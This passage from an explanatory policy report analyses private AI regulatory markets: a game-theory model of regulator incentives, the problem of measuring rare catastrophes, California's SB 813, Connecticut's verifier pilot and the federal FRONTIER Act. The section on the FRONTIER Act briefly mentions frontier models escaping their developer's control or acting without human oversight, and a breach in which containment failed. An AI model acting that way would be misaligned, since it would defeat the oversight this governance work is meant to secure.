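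### Changing what regulators are paid for

A government could also try to make it profitable for private regulators to be strict. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) tested two ways to do this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread as players copy others who do well.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator chooses to be careful or lax. Careful regulators invest in good ways to detect unsafe conduct, which costs them one unit more. In the main example, a careful regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company and a lax one has no chance.

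The AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% risk of disaster. If a regulator catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Before they act, companies can see whether their regulator is careful. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a careful regulator.

The government then adds a payment of 1.2 units for each company regulated. It can pay a bounty, which a regulator earns only by catching unsafe conduct. Or it can make what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant payment, which a regulator keeps unless the government finds that it missed unsafe conduct. The model's formulas give regulators the following net incomes:

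| What companies do | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant payment, careful regulator | Vigilant payment, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why the main result holds. Under a bounty, a careful regulator's clients behave safely for fear of being caught, so the regulator catches nobody and loses money. Under the vigilant payment it earns 0.2, while a lax regulator earns nothing because its clients behave unsafely and it fails to catch them.

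Bova and colleagues found that with bounties, no regulator invests in the long run, and companies behave as if they had no regulator. With vigilant payments, many regulators invest, and companies become safer where society would benefit. Some regulators still become lax, because a lax regulator earns more than a careful one when companies always act safely.

The choice of numbers is somewhat unfair to bounties, because a bounty of 1.2 units would not cover the cost of careful regulation even if every company were unsafe. It would have to exceed about 1.67 units to do so. But a bounty of any size would pay nothing to a regulator whose clients had all been deterred from unsafe behavior.

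Hadfield and Clark's licence resembles a vigilant payment, since a regulator keeps its income unless the government finds that it has failed. The model therefore gives some support to their reply, but it also shows how much the reply depends on the government discovering what the regulators missed.

Bova and colleagues' model does not test Weil's main objection. Companies in it are matched with regulators and cannot shop for a lenient one, and the incentive comes from the government, not from the companies. Bova and colleagues themselves expect that, in an open market, AI companies would pay more to regulators they thought would evaluate them favourably.

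### Measuring rare catastrophes

A government can take away a bad regulator's licence only if it can tell which regulators are bad. It could soon learn this from accident counts for self-driving cars, but a clean record is weak evidence of good regulation when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

Suppose that the clients of a good regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a bad one have a 5% chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, under the good regulator and 0.95⁵, or about 77%, under the bad one. Both will probably have clean records. If the government initially thought a regulator was equally likely to be good or bad, five clean years would make it only 55% confident that the regulator was good. Reaching 95% confidence would take more than 70 clean years, and by then the technology and the regulator's methods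 would have changed many times.

Hadfield and Clark's bioweapon example avoids this problem by having experts judge the quality of a regulator's testing. Test results would then stand in for outcomes, but they can mislead. Cheng, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point to data contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, and to developers reporting results selectively. A licensed regulator could reduce both problems by keeping its tests secret and sending the government every result. It would be harder to show that passing the tests makes a catastrophe less likely, because the danger also depends on who uses a model and how well the developer protects it from theft.

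Near misses might be a better substitute, since they happen more often than catastrophes. Weil mentions a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that could also cause much worse accidents. A government could compare how often each regulator's clients have such incidents. But if licences depended on the count, regulators and developers would have a reason to hide incidents.

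Testing also achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. A forum post, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, makes this criticism of today's evaluation groups, which lack legal backing. A regulatory market would partly answer the criticism, because private regulators could impose requirements and fines. But Hadfield and Clark say little about what a developer would have to do if its frontier model failed a bioweapon test.

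A law can cover too little even where outcomes are easy to measure. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The center also warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public.

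### Too few developers

Hadfield and Clark say that each private regulator needs several clients and a real risk of losing them to a rival, but frontier AI may not have enough developers for that. If five developers shared three regulators, for example, no regulator could have more than three clients, and at least one would have only one or two. A regulator could lose half its income or more if one client left, which would make it very hard for it to be strict. The game model, with its 50 companies, does not cover this case.

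Besides easy switching and caps on market share, Hadfield and Clark suggest antitrust enforcement against regulators that collude. They also expect a global market to support more regulators than a national one. That would help with facial recognition, which many companies sell. It would help less with frontier models, because largely the same developers supply many countries. Testing companies could earn some income from smaller developers, but only if the law also required those developers to hire a regulator.

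The small number of developers also weakens the argument that the scheme would give a government fewer organizations to supervise. Supervising ten regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 banks or employers that use AI. But if there are five frontier developers, supervising three regulators instead would not be much easier, and the government would know less about the developers.

### Government capacity and direct regulation

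A regulatory market would still need public money and government experts, and Hadfield and Clark say it cannot make up for a lack of political will to regulate the technology industry. They also describe the opposite danger, that legislators might respond to a serious accident by dictating the details of regulation themselves. Companies that expected this might be less willing to cooperate with private regulators.

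In April 2024 a workshop in Toronto brought together 33 experts from across North America to consider how to put the idea into practice. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield used to direct, hosted it, and Hadfield gave a presentation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute’s *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, the resulting report concluded that the foundations were in place but that three areas needed more work:

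- **Government capacity:** governments need clear goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and more responsive ways of overseeing private regulators.
- **Market infrastructure:** the market needs licensing systems, insurance and clear guidance.
- **Implementation:** governments should run pilot projects to test the approach and improve the tools for licensing and evaluation.

The missing pieces include the government's goals and its licensing system, the two main things the state must provide in a regulatory market. The experts' support for pilots is therefore easier to accept than the claim that the foundations already exist.

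Some critics would make the government the main regulator. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal officials to examine each covered frontier developer from the start. Officials would test the developer's models, inspect its safety practices, and decide whether its safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it. Accredited private verifiers might later assist, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

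This approach has clear advantages for frontier AI. A developer could not shop for a lenient examiner, and the small number of developers would help instead of being a problem. The government would need experts, but supervising private regulators would require them too. But Hadfield and Clark's argument about investment still applies. ARI's plan leaves room for private firms to develop testing tools, though those firms might attract less money without a legal requirement to hire them.

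Bova and colleagues also compared regulatory markets with direct regulation. When both detected unsafe conduct equally well, direct regulation deterred all of it where society would benefit from more safety. But it slowed companies down when the risks were low enough that society would prefer speed. Private regulators did this less, because they stopped investing in detection where it did not deter anyone. Since a government may not know how large the risks are, Bova and colleagues favour the market, with the government monitoring it closely.

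That advantage shrinks when an AI disaster would do great harm to outsiders. In the model, once that harm reaches about 20% of the social benefit of getting new AI capabilities as soon as possible, slowing companies down too much is no longer an important concern. For catastrophic risks, then, the model offers less reason to prefer private regulators, unless they are better than the government at detecting danger. Hadfield and Clark expect them to become better as investment flows in, but the comparison assumes the two are equally good at it.

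## Bills and pilots that use private AI verifiers

American lawmakers have begun to give private organizations a formal role in assessing AI, though none of their measures creates a full regulatory market. Connecticut has authorized a voluntary pilot, California has passed a framework for private verifiers, and Virginia has ordered a study. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because it would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed verifier.

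### Private governance and California's SB 813

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, calls his version of the idea "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. According to Weil, the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

Under the approach that Fathom promotes, the state sets safety goals and approves several independent verification organizations (IVOs), which develop technical criteria and check AI products against them. A regulatory market requires companies to take part, but this scheme is voluntary, so it has to offer them something in return.

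The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made a developer immune from civil suits over harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the state attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

Immunity gives developers a strong reason to volunteer. But people injured by a certified model could not have sued its developer, so they would have borne most of the losses from a lax verifier's mistakes. Immunity would also have removed much of the developer's reason to buy liability insurance, so insurers could not have acted as a second check.

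The bill then changed, and by January 2026 it required a state agency to set up a commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source. The legislature passed SB 813 on August 30, 2026, although Weil wrote that it had failed. The bill tracker LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records votes of 67–6 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate. The governor approved the bill on September 9, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the bill as a framework for IVOs to assess the safety, risks and safeguards of AI systems.

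### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut offers companies much less than immunity. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires the state's Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot with no more than five IVOs. The pilot takes effect on October 1, 2027, and ends on March 31, 2031.

Certification helps a company only when a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage. The company can then present the certification as evidence if the harm falls within the scope the state approved for that IVO. The act creates no presumption that a certified company behaved responsibly, so a court could give the evidence little weight. The company cannot use the certification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction that the IVO required.

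The act gives private organizations more influence over the goals of regulation than Hadfield and Clark would. Each applicant lists the harms it intends to prevent and proposes, for each risk, a definition of the acceptable level, a way to measure it and a numerical target. The state mostly reviews these proposals, although Fathom describes it as setting the safety goals. This brings back part of the democratic deficit, but the department can reject an applicant whose targets are too weak.

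The department can suspend or remove an IVO whose methods are ineffective or misleading. It can also do so if a certified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, but only if the harm reveals a material weakness in the IVO's methods. That condition is sensible because even a good verifier's clients will sometimes have accidents. But applying it will take technical expertise, and the act requires the department to run the pilot "within available appropriations".

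The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it takes effect. In that time it has to approve IVOs, which then have to find customers and assess their models. The evaluation could show whether companies want certification, but it is unlikely to show whether certified models cause less harm.

Hadfield endorsed the pilot in Fathom's announcement, praising it for turning the concept of independent verification into "a working framework". The announcement does not describe her as an adviser on the legislation or mention Clark.

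As introduced, a Virginia bill would have let IVOs apply for licences from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that became law, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead directs a legislative commission to study whether an IVO framework is feasible. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist and what a framework would cost. It has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. It is reasonable to address measurement before licensing, since a state that cannot measure the risk will struggle to tell a strict verifier from a lax one. The law set a deadline of November 1, 2026 for the commission's report.

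### The FRONTIER Act's requirements

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. They developed it from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much broader discussion draft from June that included audits and assessments by IVOs.

The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Bigger companies would have further duties, depending on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

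- **Large frontier developers** have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow it.
- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. They must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

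The IVO's task is much harder than the auditor's because an IVO would have to judge whether a company's framework is adequate, not just whether the company follows it. A company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still pass the yearly audit. The SEC's examinations of credit rating agencies have a similar limit.

The bill covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that helps someone make or release a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The IVO's assessment must cover models that the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

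### What counts as acceptable risk

Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. The comparison must account for the likelihood and size of both.

This standard could permit a great deal of risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage (an expected loss of $10 billion) and expected benefits of $50 billion. On a simple reading, the model would pass even if a $100 million safeguard could halve the risk, because the definition includes no test of whether the developer could cheaply do more. It also does not require that the people who bear the risk receive the benefits.

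Hadfield and Clark's bioweapon example uses a stricter principle, under which a model's usefulness to everyone else would not offset a failure.

The bill's definition also leaves much of the value judgment to the verifiers. Congress would set the general principle, but IVOs would propose how to estimate a model's benefits and weigh them against a small chance of mass death. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would decide whether their methods were adequate.

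### Licensing and removing verifiers

An organization that wants a licence must submit a plan to the under secretary. The plan sets out:

- the tests, measurements and other methods it would use to assess developers
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date
- any subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

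The under secretary can grant the licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate, a judgment that requires considerable expertise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. The bill provides for panels of outside experts on particular risks to advise the under secretary on licences, much like the expert group in the bioweapon example.

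An applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill does not define independence, but it requires the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make IVOs report their sources of funding. If the rules barred IVOs from earning most of their income from one developer, few might qualify, because the market has so few customers. Strict limits on hiring from AI companies would conflict with Clark and Hadfield's hope that experts will leave those companies to become private regulators.

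The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of the following:

- Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified do not meet the standard for acceptable risk.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill's section on verification.

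Even when a model falls short, the IVO keeps its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution, and the developer then failed to act. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, and it resembles the vigilant payment in Bova and colleagues' model.

As in that model, the incentive works only if the government can discover what the verifier missed. The bill helps by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to carry it out.

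Other checks on verifiers are weak. The section on verification sets fines for developers but none for IVOs. It also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Credit rating agencies had similar protection from investors' lawsuits before 2008. The protection might persuade more organizations to become IVOs, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small testing company. But it makes losing the licence almost the only penalty for careless work. Developers get no such protection, so people harmed by a model could still sue the company that built it.

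### Who selects and pays the verifier

The developer selects its own IVO. Section 5 of the bill requires a very large frontier developer to "retain" a licensed IVO but does not specify who pays. The developer would presumably pay, as Weil expects, unless the under secretary's rules provide otherwise.

The bill is stricter about the yearly auditor than about IVOs. A developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's results, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Section 5 contains no similar rules for IVOs, although IVOs make the more important judgment. The under secretary could add such rules by regulation.

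Section 5 also does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO that has criticized it. Doing this quietly would be hard, because the under secretary receives each assessment at the same time as the developer. But an IVO that wanted to keep a client would still have reason to soften its findings before sending them.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

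### What happens after a bad assessment

An IVO must report at least every six months. It has a right of access to unredacted documents, systems and staff, and a developer that refuses can face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill makes this access mandatory, whereas in 2020 Clark and Hadfield hoped that companies would trust private regulators with sensitive data.

If the IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original assessment, the developer must send the opinion to the under secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

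However, section 5 does not directly order the developer to make the changes. The under secretary has to write rules about when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might fill this gap. Unlike a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, an IVO cannot impose requirements or collect fines. This keeps coercive power with public officials but leaves the IVO dependent on them when a developer refuses to cooperate.

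Under the bill, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

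### Which models the bill covers

The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less computing power than this.

Anthropic would probably still count as a frontier developer, because a company needs only one model above the threshold and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". But the duties apply to frontier models, so a developer could release a highly capable model that fell below the threshold without publishing a report on it, and the IVO would not have to assess its risks.

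The under secretary could not correct this, because the bill allows officials to raise the threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill also requires them to choose a level that captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Allowing officials to move it in either direction would be a simple improvement.

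The financial thresholds create another gap. A company must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a developer that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned little would not have to hire an IVO. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill would cover only a "handful" of companies and defended the narrow coverage as a way to spare start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

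States might be unable to fill these gaps, because the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so it is unclear whether a state could still require audits of models below the threshold. Connecticut's pilot might be allowed to continue because joining is voluntary.

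### The bill's prospects

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. In early September, the main committee, Energy and Commerce, had not yet acted on it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification of AI. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, called it imperfect and only a first step. Americans for Responsible Innovation would prefer direct federal examination of developers.

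### How the schemes compare

The table uses the March 2025 version of SB 813, because it shows the most generous form of the voluntary approach.

| | Hadfield and Clark | SB 813 (2025 version) | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory?** | Yes, for every target | No | No | Yes, for very large frontier developers |
| **Who sets outcomes?** | Government | Private certifiers | IVOs propose them and the state reviews them | Congress sets a principle, IVOs propose how to apply it and an official approves their plans |
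| **Who chooses the verifier?** | Target | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| **Who pays?** | Target | Typically the developer | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Effect on developer's liability** | None specified | Immunity for harm from certified models | Certification is evidence in some private suits | None |
| **Sanction for a lax verifier** | Conditions on its licence, suspension or revocation | Attorney general controls who may certify | Suspension or loss of approval | Loss of licence |

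In all four schemes the developer chooses its verifier, so Weil's objection applies to each. But a lenient verifier would help a developer more in some schemes than in others. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, it could have saved the developer from paying any damages. In Connecticut, it provides only evidence that a court may discount. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would spare the developer a critical report to the government and the public, but would not protect it from lawsuits if its model caused harm.
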